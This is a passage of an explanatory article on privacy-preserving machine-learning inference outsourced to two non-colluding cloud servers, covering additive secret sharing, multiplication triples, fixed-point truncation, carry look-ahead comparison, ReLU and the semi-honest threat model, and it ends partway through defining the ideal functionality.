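# Private machine-learning inference outsourced to two servers: threat models, adapting earlier protocols, and costs

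## What is outsourced private inference, and who does what?

Outsourced private inference runs a trained machine-learning model on rented cloud servers while hiding both the model and the data from the companies that operate those servers. "Inference" means applying a trained model to a new input to get a prediction. The technique comes from secure multi-party computation, the branch of cryptography in which several parties compute a result from their combined private inputs and learn only that result. The two-server form splits the work between two clouds run by different companies that do not pool what they hold.

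Suppose a hospital has trained a model to estimate a patient's risk of some disease from weight, height, heart rate and blood pressure. Training took money, skilled staff and many sensitive records, so the hospital wants to sell predictions without releasing the model. It would also rather rent clouds than run a prediction server day and night. A patient wants a prediction but will not show a health record to the hospital or to a cloud company. The hospital therefore splits every secret number in the model into two random-looking parts, called shares, and sends one share to each of two clouds. The patient does the same with the four measurements. The clouds exchange messages and compute on the shares until each has one share of the prediction, which is useless without the other. The patient fetches both shares and adds them to get the prediction.

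In a medical example, the hospital is the model provider, the patient is the client, and two clouds are the servers. *Optimizing Secure Decision Tree Inference Outsourcing* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses this arrangement for decision trees and gives a medical institution and a patient as its example. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Outsourced Convolutional Neural Network Predictions* (Li, Chow and colleagues, 2020) uses it for neural networks.

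| Party | Holds | Sends | Receives | Must not learn | May go offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model in the clear | One share of each secret parameter to each server | Nothing | The client's input, the prediction | After uploading the model's shares |
| Client | The input in the clear | One share of each input value to each server | Both shares of the prediction | Anything about the model beyond the prediction and some public sizes | After uploading the input's shares, until it collects the answer |
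| Each of the two servers | One share of the model and one of the input | Protocol messages to the other server, its share of the prediction to the client | Shares from provider and client, messages from the other server | The model, the input, intermediate values, the prediction | Not while a query is running |

The provider receives nothing, so it has no messages from which to extract the patient's data. The client also has little to do. For a record of 57 numbers, Zheng and colleagues measured 0.91 kilobytes of client traffic, which matches two eight-byte shares per number plus two more for the answer.

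In the same design, everyone knows the depth of the tree, the number of input values and the number of bits per value. The thresholds, the choice of input value at each node and the predictions at the leaves stay secret.

Hiding the model from the cloud that hosts it helps prevent theft, since a host with a readable copy could start its own prediction business. Li and colleagues add that someone who can read a model's parameters can mount stronger attacks, such as testing whether a particular person's record was in the training data or finding a tiny change to an input that flips the prediction. Hiding the model therefore also helps protect the patients whose records were used to train it.

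### The client–server setting

Much of the literature studies a client–server setting, with no cloud servers between the two parties. The hospital runs the model on its own machine, where it can read every parameter, and the patient's device computes the answer jointly with that machine. In *OptiPrime* (2026), a current example, the client holds the input and the server holds the weights (the numbers a network learned in training). The weights never leave the server, and the two exchange intermediate values only in encrypted or secret-shared form.

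In *Fusion*, Dong, Weng and colleagues (2022) sort secure-inference systems by what the client does. In the outsourcing scenario, the client supplies a query and collects a result but "does not participate in the inference computations". In the non-outsourcing scenario, the client is one of the computing parties and interacts with the server throughout.

Li and colleagues object that many client–server protocols require the client to stay online and answer messages, which burdens the client and adds network delay. This matters a good deal for a phone on a bad connection. In *Securely and Efficiently Outsourcing Decision Tree Inference*, Zheng, Duan and colleagues (2020) make the same complaint about earlier decision tree protocols and report reducing the client's traffic by a factor of up to 163.

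For protocol designers, the bigger difference is who can read the model. *Secure Sparse Matrix Multiplications and their Applications to Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes input parties from computing parties. Data owners secret-share their data among separate servers and then disconnect while the servers compute, so any number of owners can take part. The paper notes that every earlier secure protocol for multiplying sparse matrices (those made up mostly of zeros) needed one computing party to know the sparse data in the clear. Neither computing party can meet that requirement when both hold only shares.

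This problem arises in specialised protocols that save effort by letting one party use what it already knows. General toolkits avoid it because they work on shares regardless of who supplied them. For example, Dong and colleagues list ABY, a general toolkit for two-party computation, under outsourcing, but run it between a client and a model owner in their own experiments.

Researchers disagree about how hard it is to adapt client–server tree protocols to outsourcing. Zheng and colleagues (2021) write that it "remains largely unclear" whether this can be done effectively. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Kangaroo*, a recent tree system, hold that the client–server model extends naturally to outsourcing, and they focus on that model for this reason. The two positions are probably closer than they sound, because the outsourced designs surveyed in *Kangaroo* replaced components of client–server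 protocols with new ones, and finding those replacements is the difficulty Zheng and colleagues mean.

Some designs for outsourced inference use one, three or four servers instead of two. Xu and colleagues prefer to outsource to a single cloud because of the cost of leasing a second server and the security issues of the double-cloud model.

### Two meanings of "outsourced"

"Outsourced" also has a looser meaning. *SecONNds* (2025) has "Secure Outsourced Neural Network Inference" in its title, but there a user sends work to a remote service provider, which computes on its own private model. Only these two parties take part, so this is the client–server setting. In the stricter sense, the provider and the client both hand shares to servers that know neither the model nor the input.

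A system is client–server if any party both computes and knows the secret weights, regardless of the paper's title.

Some systems fall in between. *FuseFSS* (2026) runs large language models on two non-colluding servers. The client can supply its input as shares and leave the computation to the servers, so its side is outsourced in the strict sense. But *FuseFSS* treats the model's parameters as public unless stated otherwise, so the provider may have no secret to protect. The design can also work with secret-shared weights, so the fourth role can be filled if needed.

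### What the two kinds of model compute

A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions, each comparing an input value with a threshold. In the notation of Zheng and colleagues, internal node $j$ compares the value $x_{\sigma(j)}$ with its threshold $y_j$ and outputs $v_j = 1$ if $x_{\sigma(j)} < y_j$ and $v_j = 0$ otherwise, where $\sigma$ is the mapping that assigns an input value to each node. A 0 leads to the left branch and a 1 to the right, until the evaluation reaches a leaf, which stores the prediction. The hospital's tree might first compare blood pressure with 140 and then, depending on the result, test heart rate or weight. Without privacy protection, evaluation takes very little computation, since a tree of depth 17 needs at most 17 comparisons, however many nodes it has. Privacy removes this advantage because the path must also stay secret. A server that sees which branch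 the evaluation takes learns something about the patient and the tree. Trees can also be large; Xu and colleagues cite pruned trees with a depth of 30 and up to a million nodes.

A neural network does much more arithmetic, in a fixed order. Each of its layers multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products (the linear part), then applies an activation function $f$ to every sum. If $X_{i-1}$ is the output of one layer and $W_i$ is the weight matrix of the next, the next output is $X_i = f(X_{i-1} \times W_i)$. The activation function is usually ReLU, the rectified linear unit, $f(u) = \max(0, u)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron with weights 2 and −4 and inputs 3 and 1 computes $6 - 4 = 2$, and ReLU outputs 2. With inputs 1 and 3, the sum is −10 and ReLU outputs 0. Convolutional networks, the standard kind for images, apply the same small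 set of weights to every patch of the picture. They also have pooling layers, which shrink the result by keeping the maximum or the average of each small block. Li and colleagues use the average because averaging is linear, whereas finding a maximum requires comparisons.

Neural networks and decision trees are hard to protect for different reasons. A neural network performs the same operations in the same order for every input, so the order reveals nothing about the input. The difficulty comes from the number of multiplications and the comparison that every ReLU requires. *SecONNds* attributes most of the online running time of nonlinear operations in current protocols to secure comparisons. A decision tree needs comparisons too, but the protocol must also fetch the right input value for each node without revealing which value it is, and find the right leaf without revealing the path to it.

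### The cryptographic tools

To share a number $x$ additively, its owner picks a random number $r$ and gives $r$ to one server and $x - r$ to the other, with all arithmetic done modulo a fixed number such as $2^{64}$. Each share alone is uniformly random, and the two add up to $x$.

Two servers can add shared numbers without communicating. To multiply two shared numbers, they must exchange messages and use up a multiplication triple, which consists of two random numbers, $a$ and $b$, and their product $ab$, all in shared form.

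Homomorphic encryption lets someone compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Additive schemes support adding encrypted numbers together and multiplying them by a number that the computing party knows in the clear. Fully homomorphic schemes can also multiply one ciphertext by another, but they require much more computation. A model owner who can read the weights needs only an additive scheme for a linear layer, because each product multiplies an encrypted input by a known weight. The traffic is modest because it depends only on the size of the layer's input and output.

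In principle, one server could run the whole inference using fully homomorphic encryption, with both the model and the query encrypted. Li and colleagues object that the provider must encrypt the model separately under each client's key. This scales poorly with the number of clients, and it gives every client a key that can decrypt the model.

Oblivious transfer (OT) is a protocol between a sender with several items and a receiver who wants one of them. The receiver gets the chosen item and learns nothing about the others, and the sender does not learn which item was chosen. A single transfer needs slow public-key operations, but a technique called OT extension turns a small fixed number of slow transfers into as many fast ones as needed.

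A garbled circuit is an encrypted Boolean circuit that one party prepares and another evaluates. The first party assigns two random labels to every wire, one for 0 and one for 1, and encrypts each gate's table so that someone with one label per input wire can decrypt exactly one output label. The evaluating party obtains the labels for its own input by oblivious transfer and works through the gates without knowing what any label stands for. Garbled circuits are good at comparisons but poor at arithmetic. *SecureML* (Mohassel and Zhang, 2017) uses one for ReLU. The circuit adds the two shares of a number and outputs the top bit, which shows whether the number is negative.

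A round is one exchange of messages that must finish before the next step can start. Each round adds network delay, which can be long because the two clouds are supposed to belong to different companies and may well be on different continents. When Zheng and colleagues ran tests with one server in London and one in Virginia, the average latency was about 75 milliseconds. At that latency, a comparison that takes 125 rounds spends more than nine seconds waiting, however fast the machines are.

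Designers therefore move work to a time when no client is waiting. The preprocessing phase covers everything the parties can do before they know the client's input, such as making multiplication triples. The online phase runs from the query to the answer. Each query still needs its own preprocessing material, because the material can be used only once. In *FuseFSS*, for example, every new query consumes fresh random masks, keys and triples. Many papers call the preprocessing phase "offline", but the term does not mean that the provider or the client is disconnected.

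### How the field got here

Two-server systems for machine learning were first built for training. Early ones fitted linear regressions to data that many people had secret-shared between two servers. In 2017, Mohassel and Zhang extended this approach to logistic regression and neural networks, and theirs was the first implemented system for training neural networks privately. The same protocols could also make predictions, because prediction is the forward half of a training step, and they could keep the input, the model and the prediction secret-shared.

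*SecureML* dealt with fairly simple networks. In 2020, Li and colleagues extended the design to convolutional networks, using garbled circuits to compute activation functions exactly, whereas others had approximated them with polynomials. The same year, Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues described Otak, a system for two non-colluding cloud providers, in *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware*. Otak uses a small amount of trusted hardware for setup and relies on two newer tools, function secret sharing and homomorphic secret sharing. Function secret sharing splits a function into two keys, so that each server evaluates its key on its own and the outputs add up to the function's value. Homomorphic secret sharing lets two servers compute on shared inputs without communicating. *FuseFSS* applies function secret sharing to the nonlinear steps of large language models.

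Protocols for decision trees came later. Zheng and colleagues published their two-server protocol in 2020, and the same five researchers called it the first design tailored for outsourced tree inference in a 2021 follow-up. But Li and colleagues mention a scheme by Aloufi and others that already outsourced tree evaluation with multi-key homomorphic encryption, where reading the result takes secret keys from several parties. Zheng and colleagues can safely claim a two-server design whose online phase uses additive secret sharing and no heavy cryptography.

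Other outsourced designs have followed, but much of the work on trees still uses the client–server setting. Xu and colleagues compare thirteen earlier schemes in their survey. Five work only between a client and a model owner, four can be outsourced to two servers, two need three servers, and two are for federated learning, in which the model is spread over several organisations.

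## How do two servers calculate with numbers neither of them can see?

Two-server protocols represent every secret number, such as a blood pressure or a network weight, as an integer from 0 to $2^\ell - 1$, where $\ell$ is the number of bits (usually 32 or 64). The servers add and multiply modulo $2^\ell$, just as an ordinary processor computes modulo $2^{64}$ when it drops the bits of a sum or product that don't fit into 64 bits.

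### Splitting a number into shares

To share a secret $x$, its owner draws $r$ at random from the $2^\ell$ possible values, each equally likely. The owner gives server 0 the share $[x]_0 = r$ and server 1 the share $[x]_1 = x - r \bmod 2^\ell$. For example, if $\ell = 4$, the arithmetic is modulo 16. To share the number 5, the owner might draw 12 for server 0, which leaves $5 - 12 = -7$, or 9 modulo 16, for server 1. The shares add up to 21, which is 5 modulo 16.

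Server 0 learns nothing from its 12, because the owner drew that number without looking at the secret. Server 1's 9 does depend on the secret, but it reveals nothing either. If the secret were 0, a draw of 7 would have produced the 9, and if it were 1, a draw of 8 would have. Each of the sixteen possible secrets has exactly one such draw. All draws are equally likely, so a 9 is equally likely whatever the secret is. This secrecy requires the draw to be truly random, but unlike most encryption, it does not rely on a hard mathematical problem, so extra computing power does not help the server.

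To open a shared number, each server sends its share to the other, which takes one round. Addition needs no messages. If the servers also hold the number 3 as shares 14 and 5, server 0 computes $12 + 14 = 26$, or 10 modulo 16, and server 1 computes $9 + 5 = 14$. Their results add up to 24, which is 8 modulo 16. Multiplying by a public constant $k$ also needs no messages, because $k[x]_0 + k[x]_1 = kx$. To double the 5, the servers double their shares modulo 16, getting 8 and 2. Only one server adds a public constant, since otherwise it would be counted twice.

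The two servers can compute any weighted sum with public weights without communicating. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (Pentyala, Golob and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a network that predicts how strongly a candidate drug binds to a protein. The drug is secret but the weights are public, so each server applies the linear layers to its own share. The part of the network that runs on secret data needs about 2.6 million multiply-and-add steps per prediction, and none of them requires a message. This method does not work if the provider's weights are secret.

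Shares are awkward to compute with on graphics processors. The fast matrix units handle floating-point numbers and 8-bit integers, and a 64-bit floating-point number represents every integer exactly only up to $2^{53}$. Almost every 64-bit share is larger than that, even when the secret is tiny, because shares are uniformly random. A single rounding error in a share changes the secret, so Pentyala and colleagues had to build exact integer matrix products for their linear layers.

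### Multiplying two secrets

When both factors are secret, the product expands into four terms:

$$xy = [x]_0[y]_0 + [x]_0[y]_1 + [x]_1[y]_0 + [x]_1[y]_1.$$

Server 0 can compute the first term and server 1 can compute the last. The two middle terms each require one number from each server, and neither server may show its number to the other.

A multiplication triple solves this problem. A dealer can supply the shares of $a$, $b$ and $c = ab$, or the servers can make them together beforehand. The servers then compute and open two differences, $d = x - a$ and $e = y - b$. Since $x = a + d$ and $y = b + e$,

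$$xy = (a+d)(b+e) = c + d\,b + e\,a + d\,e.$$

Both servers now know $d$ and $e$, so the right-hand side contains only shared numbers, public multiples of shared numbers and one public constant. Each server can evaluate it on its own shares, and one of them (server 1 here) adds $de$. The product of 5 and 3 modulo 16 works out as follows:

| Number | Server 0's share | Server 1's share | Value modulo 16 |
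|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| $y$ | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| $a$ | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| $b$ | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| $c = ab$ | 9 | 13 | 6 |
| $d = x - a$ | 10 | 4 | 14, opened |
| $e = y - b$ | 1 | 8 | 9, opened |
| $xy$ | 1 | 14 | 15 |

Server 0 computes its final share as $9 + 14 \cdot 13 + 9 \cdot 2 = 209$, which is 1 modulo 16. Server 1 computes $13 + 14 \cdot 13 + 9 \cdot 5 + 14 \cdot 9 = 366$, which is 14 modulo 16. The shares add up to 15, the product of the inputs 5 and 3, and neither server has seen the inputs or the product.

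The opened numbers reveal nothing about $x$ and $y$, because $a$ and $b$ hide them in the same way that $r$ hides a secret in its shares. Each $a$ and $b$ is safe to use only once. If the servers reused $a$ for another secret $x'$, they would open $x - a$ and $x' - a$, and could subtract one from the other to learn $x - x'$.

Each multiplication takes one round, in which each server sends two numbers. Multiplications that do not depend on each other can share a round, so a thousand of them also take one round, but with a thousand times the traffic.

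### Matrix triples and a fixed model

The same algebra works for matrices. Let $X$ be the input to a layer and $W$ its weight matrix. The servers hold shares of random matrices $A$ and $B$, with the same dimensions as $X$ and $W$, and of $C = AB$. They open $D = X - A$ and $E = W - B$, and then

$$XW = (A+D)(B+E) = C + AE + DB + DE.$$

Server $i$ computes $[XW]_i = [C]_i + [A]_iE + D[B]_i$, and server 1 adds $DE$. The only change is that the order of the factors now matters.

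A matrix triple reduces communication because the servers open each entry once instead of once per product. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs needs 1,048,576 products. With a separate triple for each product, each server sends about 2.1 million numbers. With a matrix triple, it sends the 1,024 entries of $D$ and the 1,048,576 entries of $E$, about half as many.

Most of what remains is $E = W - B$, which does not depend on the client's input. While the hospital's model stays the same, the servers can keep $B$ and reuse the $E$ they have already opened. Each query then needs a new $A$, a matching $C = AB$ and the opening of $D$, for which each server sends only 1,024 numbers. The servers must never reuse $A$, because two openings under the same $A$ would reveal the difference between two patients' inputs. If the hospital retrains its model, the servers also need a new $B$, because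 opening $W' - B$ after $W - B$ would reveal exactly how the weights changed.

In *Securely Outsourcing Neural Network Inference to the Cloud with Lightweight Techniques*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues describe Sonic, an outsourced system for convolutional networks that doesn't use this saving. It multiplies inputs and weights one pair at a time, and each product takes $4\ell$ bits of traffic, counting both directions. For the layer above, with 32-bit numbers, the formula gives 16.8 megabytes, close to the 17.33 megabytes they measured. With a matrix triple and a reused $E$, the same layer would need about 8 kilobytes per query.

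Liu and colleagues simplify batch normalisation, a step in many networks that rescales each value using a mean and a variance recorded in training. Computing it directly requires a division, which is awkward on shares. The model owner instead combines the recorded numbers into one factor and one offset before splitting them into shares, so the servers need only one multiplication and one addition per value.

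### Fractions and truncation

Neural networks calculate with fractions, but shares are integers. Floating-point arithmetic on shares exists, but the best protocol takes 49 rounds for a single addition, according to *SoK*, a survey of truncation methods (Harth-Kitzerow, Suresh and Carle, 2025). Practical systems use fixed-point numbers instead. They multiply a fraction by $2^f$, where $f$ is the number of fractional bits, round the result to the nearest integer and share that integer. With $f = 16$, the number 1.5 becomes 98,304.

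Negative numbers occupy the upper half of the range, so the top bit of the stored integer gives the sign, with 1 for negative numbers and 0 for the rest. In an example from Liu and colleagues with eight bits, three fractional, −2.5 becomes $256 - 20 = 236$. The same format stores 0.2555 as 2, which stands for 0.25, so some precision is lost before any calculation starts.

Multiplication doubles the number of fractional bits. In the same format, 1.5 is 12 and 1.25 is 10. Their product is 120, which represents 1.875 with six fractional bits. Multiplying by 10 again gives 1,200, which does not fit into eight bits and wraps around to 176, which represents a negative number. The servers must therefore divide each product by $2^f$, a step called truncation, before they go on. Dividing 120 by 8 gives 15, which is 1.875 with three fractional bits. Decision trees can largely avoid truncation because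 they compare numbers and then multiply by 0 or 1, which adds no fractional bits.

Mohassel and Zhang introduced a way to truncate without exchanging messages. Server 0 shifts its share right by $f$ bits. Server 1 negates its share, shifts it and negates the result. The two new shares add up to roughly the right answer, but the sum can be wrong in two ways. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues illustrate both in *On Probabilistic Truncation in Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* by dropping four bits from the number 75 modulo 256. The correct result is 4, which is $75/16 \approx 4.7$ rounded down.

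- With shares 245 and 86, server 0 gets 15. Server 1 negates 86 to 170, shifts it to 10 and ends with −10. The sum is 5, which is off by one.
- With shares 43 and 32, server 0 gets 2. Server 1 negates 32 to 224, shifts it to 14 and ends with −14. The sum is −12, which is useless.

The off-by-one error comes from a carry between the dropped digits and hardly matters, because it affects only the last fractional bit. The large error happens when 75 plus the random mask exceeds 255. Server 0's share then wraps around and loses 256, which makes the result 16 too small after the shift. This happens with 75 of the 256 possible masks.

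Larger numbers wrap around more often, so designers leave spare bits at the top. In *Client-Aided Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Miao, Shi and colleagues allow local truncation only when the whole-number and fractional bits together total far less than $\ell$. For numbers smaller than $2^{\ell_x}$ in size, Zhou and colleagues give the failure probability as $1/2^{\ell - \ell_x - 1}$, which is best read as an upper limit. If $\ell = 64$ and each factor has five whole-number bits and 16 fractional bits, the product has 42 bits and the limit is about one in two million. With 26 fractional bits in each factor, the product has 62 bits and the limit is one in two.

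The second setting was the published recommendation of Piranha, a platform for running such protocols on graphics processors. Its reported accuracy was good only because the code used a fixed number where the protocol calls for a random mask. The fixed number happened to prevent wrap-around, but it also hides nothing. When Zhou and colleagues restored the random masks and reran the tests, the two-server accuracy of the image classifier AlexNet on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten classes, fell from 69.63% to 12.74%, little better than guessing. Piranha used a variant in which the parties open a masked value and shift it in public, but that variant has the same failure probability.

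Even a tiny rate of truncation failures matters in a long enough calculation. *High Performance Logistic Regression for Privacy-Preserving Genome Analysis* (2020) describes a training job with more than seven billion secure multiplications, where failed truncations became a concern. The job's activation function brought many of the wrong values back into a sensible range. ReLU gives less protection because it passes on a huge positive number unchanged.

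The remedy with the least overhead is to use fewer fractional bits. According to Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues, 15 bits proved more suitable for 64-bit shares in later experiments, and many systems use 12 to 16. Truncating both factors before multiplying them also works and brought AlexNet back to 69.62%, but it doubles the number of truncations.

Designers can also truncate less often. The genome system truncates each dot product once, after summing it. *TruncFormer* (2024), a framework for language models, calculates in advance how large each intermediate result can get and truncates only where the next result might overflow. Training can also help. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues found that models trained with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps weights small, need fewer spare bits.

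If the servers are willing to exchange messages, they can remove the large error altogether. In one method, they open $x + r$, where they hold shares of the random number $r$ and of each of its bits. They first make sure that the top bit of $x$ is 0. The top bit of the opened sum then differs from the top bit of $r$ exactly when the lower bits carried over, and the servers can use that difference, still in shared form, to correct the result. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues sort the available methods roughly as follows:

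| Method | Off-by-one error | Large error | Spare bits | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift each share locally | Yes | Sometimes | Many | None between two servers |
| Open a masked value and correct it with the mask's bits | Yes | No | One | One opening, plus the work of making shared random bits |
| Shift each share and compute both missing carries | No | No | One | Two circuits that extract carry bits |
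| Convert to shared bits, shift and convert back | No | No | None | Boolean adders, with at least about $\log_2 \ell$ rounds |

Local truncation requires no communication, but its spare bits make computation less efficient. *Privacy-Preserving Inference for Quantized BERT Models* (2025) describes truncation as inefficient for this reason. In a four-server comparison cited by Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues, the method with one spare bit was twice as efficient as local truncation, which needed 80-bit arithmetic on 64-bit machines to reach the same failure rate. They also tried choosing a method for each layer separately. With shares of only 32 bits, their protocols matched the unprotected accuracy of VGG-16, a large image network, on the ImageNet benchmark. This shows that short shares can be accurate enough, but the protocols need three or four servers, so it doesn't show that two servers can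 reach the same accuracy as efficiently.

Researchers have also disputed whether local truncation is secure. Under the standard definition, a truncation protocol must behave as if a trusted party had truncated the number and handed out fresh shares. Local truncation does not quite do this, because whether the off-by-one error occurs depends on the same random mask used to make the servers' shares. Someone who held one share and also saw the result could in principle learn a little about the discarded digits. As Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues recount it, critics concluded that such methods are insecure under the standard definition, and the designers of a system called Orca switched to fresh randomness. Santos and colleagues then showed that the older methods are provably secure under a weaker definition that describes what they actually compute. This resolves the dispute only for people who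 accept that definition. The practical leak seems small, since the servers never see the result in outsourced inference.

### Comparing two secrets

A server cannot tell from its own share whether a number is negative. Pentyala and colleagues give an example modulo 256. Server 0 holds 201. If server 1 holds 60, the secret is 5, and if server 1 holds 50, the secret is 251, which stands for −5.

To compare $x$ with $y$, the servers subtract their shares locally and get shares of $\Delta = y - x$. If the subtraction does not overflow, the top bit of $\Delta$ is 1 when $x$ exceeds $y$ and 0 otherwise. With four bits, which cover −8 to 7, comparing $x = -5$ with $y = 7$ gives a difference of 12, whose top bit is 1 even though $x$ is smaller. Keeping every value below $2^{\ell-2}$ in absolute value prevents this overflow.

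A decision tree node tests whether $x < y$, which requires the top bit of $x - y$. Zheng and colleagues extract the top bit of $y - x$, which gives the opposite answer unless the two values are equal. Reversing the subtraction corrects this and adds no work.

What remains is to find the top bit of a shared number. Call server 0's share of $\Delta$ $a$ and server 1's share $b$, and write both in binary, with bits $a_0, a_1, \ldots$ and $b_0, b_1, \ldots$ starting from the lowest. Each server knows its own bits. Adding the two numbers as in school arithmetic gives the top bit

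$$\Delta_{\ell-1} = a_{\ell-1} \oplus b_{\ell-1} \oplus c_{\ell-1},$$

where $\oplus$ means addition modulo 2 and $c_{\ell-1}$ is the carry that arrives from the lower positions. Only the carry is hard to get, because it depends on the lower bits of both shares. The servers compute it on shared bits, using the same rules as before with a modulus of 2: addition is local, and multiplication uses up a triple of bits. To turn $a_i$ into a shared bit, server 0 keeps $a_i$ and server 1 takes 0, which requires no message.

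The ripple-carry adder works from the lowest bit upwards:

$$c_{i+1} = a_ib_i \oplus (a_i \oplus b_i)\,c_i.$$

A bit position produces a carry if both of its bits are 1, or if exactly one of them is 1 and a carry comes in. Each carry therefore depends on the one from the position below, and when the bits are split into shares, computing each carry takes a round of communication between two distant clouds.

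A carry look-ahead adder avoids most of the waiting. It first computes two signals for each position. The generate signal $G_i = a_ib_i$ is 1 if the position produces a carry by itself, and the propagate signal $P_i = a_i \oplus b_i$ is 1 if it hands on an incoming carry. For four bits, the carry into the top position is

$$c_3 = G_2 \oplus P_2G_1 \oplus P_2P_1G_0.$$

In words, a carry reaches the top if position 2 generates one, if position 1 generates one and position 2 hands it on, or if position 0 generates one and both of the others hand it on. None of these products has to wait for a lower carry. The servers can also merge neighbouring positions into a block with its own pair of signals:

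$$(G'', P'') \diamond (G', P') = (G'' \oplus P''G',\; P''P').$$

Here the double-primed signals belong to the higher position. For four bits, the servers compute the three $G_i$ in one round and merge positions 2 and 1 in the next. In the last round, they merge that block with position 0 to get $c_3$.

As in the multiplication example, 5 has shares 12 and 9, and 3 has shares 14 and 5. To get shares of $y - x$ for $x = 5$ and $y = 3$, server 0 computes $14 - 12 = 2$ and server 1 computes $5 - 9 = -4$, which is 12 modulo 16. For $x = 3$ and $y = 5$, the servers get 14 and 4.

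| | $x = 5$, $y = 3$ | $x = 3$, $y = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Server 0's share $a$ | 0010 | 1110 |
| Server 1's share $b$ | 1100 | 0100 |
| $G_2, G_1, G_0$ | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| $P_2, P_1, P_0$ | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Signals of the merged positions 2 and 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Carry $c_3$ | 0 | 1 |
| $a_3 \oplus b_3$ | 1 | 1 |
| Top bit of $y - x$ | 1, so $x$ exceeds $y$ | 0, so it does not |

The top bits of the shares add up to 1 in both columns, so the answers differ only because of the carry. The servers hold the signals and carries in the table only as shares, so neither server can see their values.

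With 64 bits, the carry into the top position depends on the 63 lower positions. Merging these in a tree reduces them to a single block in six rounds. Computing the generate signals takes one more round, for a total of seven. Zheng and colleagues compare this with 125 rounds for the ripple-carry adder in their earlier system. Between London and Virginia, the change cuts the wait for a comparison from more than nine seconds to about half a second. The comparisons at all nodes of a decision tree can run in the same seven rounds, because none depends on another.

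Both versions need $3\ell - 5 = 187$ bit multiplications. In the look-ahead version, 63 of them produce the generate signals, and each of the 62 merges takes two. A look-ahead adder needs more gates than a ripple-carry adder only when it computes every carry, as it normally does, but a comparison needs just the top carry.

The older ripple-carry adder can take 63 rounds instead of 125. The figure of 125 fits an adder that spends two rounds on every position after the lowest, one to multiply the incoming carry and one to combine the result with $a_ib_i$ through a logical OR, which also needs a multiplication. The two terms can never both be 1, so the servers can replace the OR with addition modulo 2, which requires no message. This difference probably explains why Liu and colleagues put the ripple-carry method at about $2\ell$ rounds and Pentyala and colleagues at about $\ell$. The look-ahead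 adder still takes only a ninth as many rounds as the 63-round version.

### From a comparison to ReLU

ReLU needs only the sign of its input and one multiplication. If $s$ is the top bit of $u$, then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u) = (1 - s)\,u.$$

The servers extract $s$ with the adder, and one of them flips its share of $s$ to get a sharing of $t = 1 - s$. They cannot yet multiply $t$ by $u$, because the shares of $t$ add up modulo 2 and those of $u$ add up modulo $2^\ell$. Suppose that $u$ is negative, so that $t = 0$, and that both servers hold a 1 as their share of $t$. These shares add up to 0 modulo 2 but to 2 as ordinary integers, so the servers would end up with $2u$ instead of 0.

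To turn the shared bit into a shared integer, the servers use the identity

$$t_0 \oplus t_1 = t_0 + t_1 - 2t_0t_1,$$

where $t_0$ and $t_1$ are their shares of the bit. For two 1s, it gives $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$. Server 0 knows $t_0$ and server 1 knows $t_1$, so they can treat each one as a secret number with the shares $(t_0, 0)$ or $(0, t_1)$ and compute the product with an ordinary triple modulo $2^\ell$. This takes one round. Decision trees need the same conversion before the servers can combine comparison results with the integers stored at the leaves.

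A last multiplication gives $tu$. For 64-bit numbers, the whole ReLU takes nine rounds: seven for the top bit, one for the conversion and one for the final product. Liu and colleagues count $20\ell - 16$ bits of traffic, which is 1,264 bits at $\ell = 64$. They count $30\ell\kappa$ bits for a garbled circuit, where $\kappa$ is the security parameter. With the usual $\kappa = 128$, that is about 246,000 bits, nearly 200 times as much. However, the garbled circuit needs the same number of rounds no matter how long the numbers are. Pentyala and colleagues use function secret sharing to reduce a ReLU to three rounds, with keys that a dealer prepares in advance.

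The servers can also reduce traffic by shortening the number before extracting its sign. The large truncation error is always a multiple of $2^{\ell-k}$, where $k$ is the number of dropped bits, so it disappears if the servers continue modulo $2^{\ell-k}$. In the failed example above, the servers got −12 instead of 4, and modulo 16 those are the same number. The result has fewer bits, which would be a drawback in a linear layer but is an advantage in a comparison. The servers then multiply the sign bit by the full-length number. Zhou and colleagues found that seven bits are enough to decide the sign in most of the models they tested, with no noticeable loss of accuracy. They calculate that this method cuts the traffic of a ReLU in ABY2.0, a two-party protocol, from 8,512 bits to 1,415.

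The servers can find a maximum using their existing method for ReLU, because $\max(u, v) = u + \mathrm{ReLU}(v - u)$. For a pooling block of four values, they compare two pairs at once and then compare the larger value from each pair. Networks usually apply ReLU to all four values before taking the maximum, but taking the maximum first gives the same answer because ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers. Liu and colleagues use this to replace four ReLUs with one in every two-by-two block.

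## What is assumed about the parties, and what is promised in return?

The methods for multiplying and comparing shared numbers keep those numbers secret only if the servers behave in certain ways. If one server shows its shares to the other, the numbers are no longer secret. Papers on private inference therefore start with a threat model, which lists who might misbehave and how, and then prove a precise guarantee that holds if the threat model is right.

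### The standard threat model

Most two-server systems assume that all parties are semi-honest. A semi-honest server follows the protocol exactly, but it keeps all the numbers it receives and tries to work out secrets from them. This assumption covers a cloud company with curious staff or an intruder who only copies a server's memory, but not an intruder who alters the software.

Zheng and colleagues use this model for decision trees. They assume that an adversary trying to learn the secrets may control the provider, the client or one server, but never both servers. The adversary must choose which party to control before the protocol starts, a restriction called static corruption.

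The security definition treats the provider, a single server and the client as separate cases. It gives no explicit guarantee against collusion between them, such as a server working with the provider. That case is worth considering because, in practice, the provider chooses and pays for the servers.

### The ideal functionality

To define what a protocol should achieve, cryptographers imagine a perfectly trustworthy party that does the whole job, and they write down what it takes in and gives out. This description is called the ideal functionality. For outsourced tree inference, Zheng and colleagues define it as follows:

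- **Input.** The provider hands over a decision tree $\mathcal{T}$ and the client hands over its input values $\mathbf{x}$. The two servers hand over nothing.
- **Computation.** The trusted party runs the tree on the input and gets $\mathcal{T}(\mathbf{x})$.
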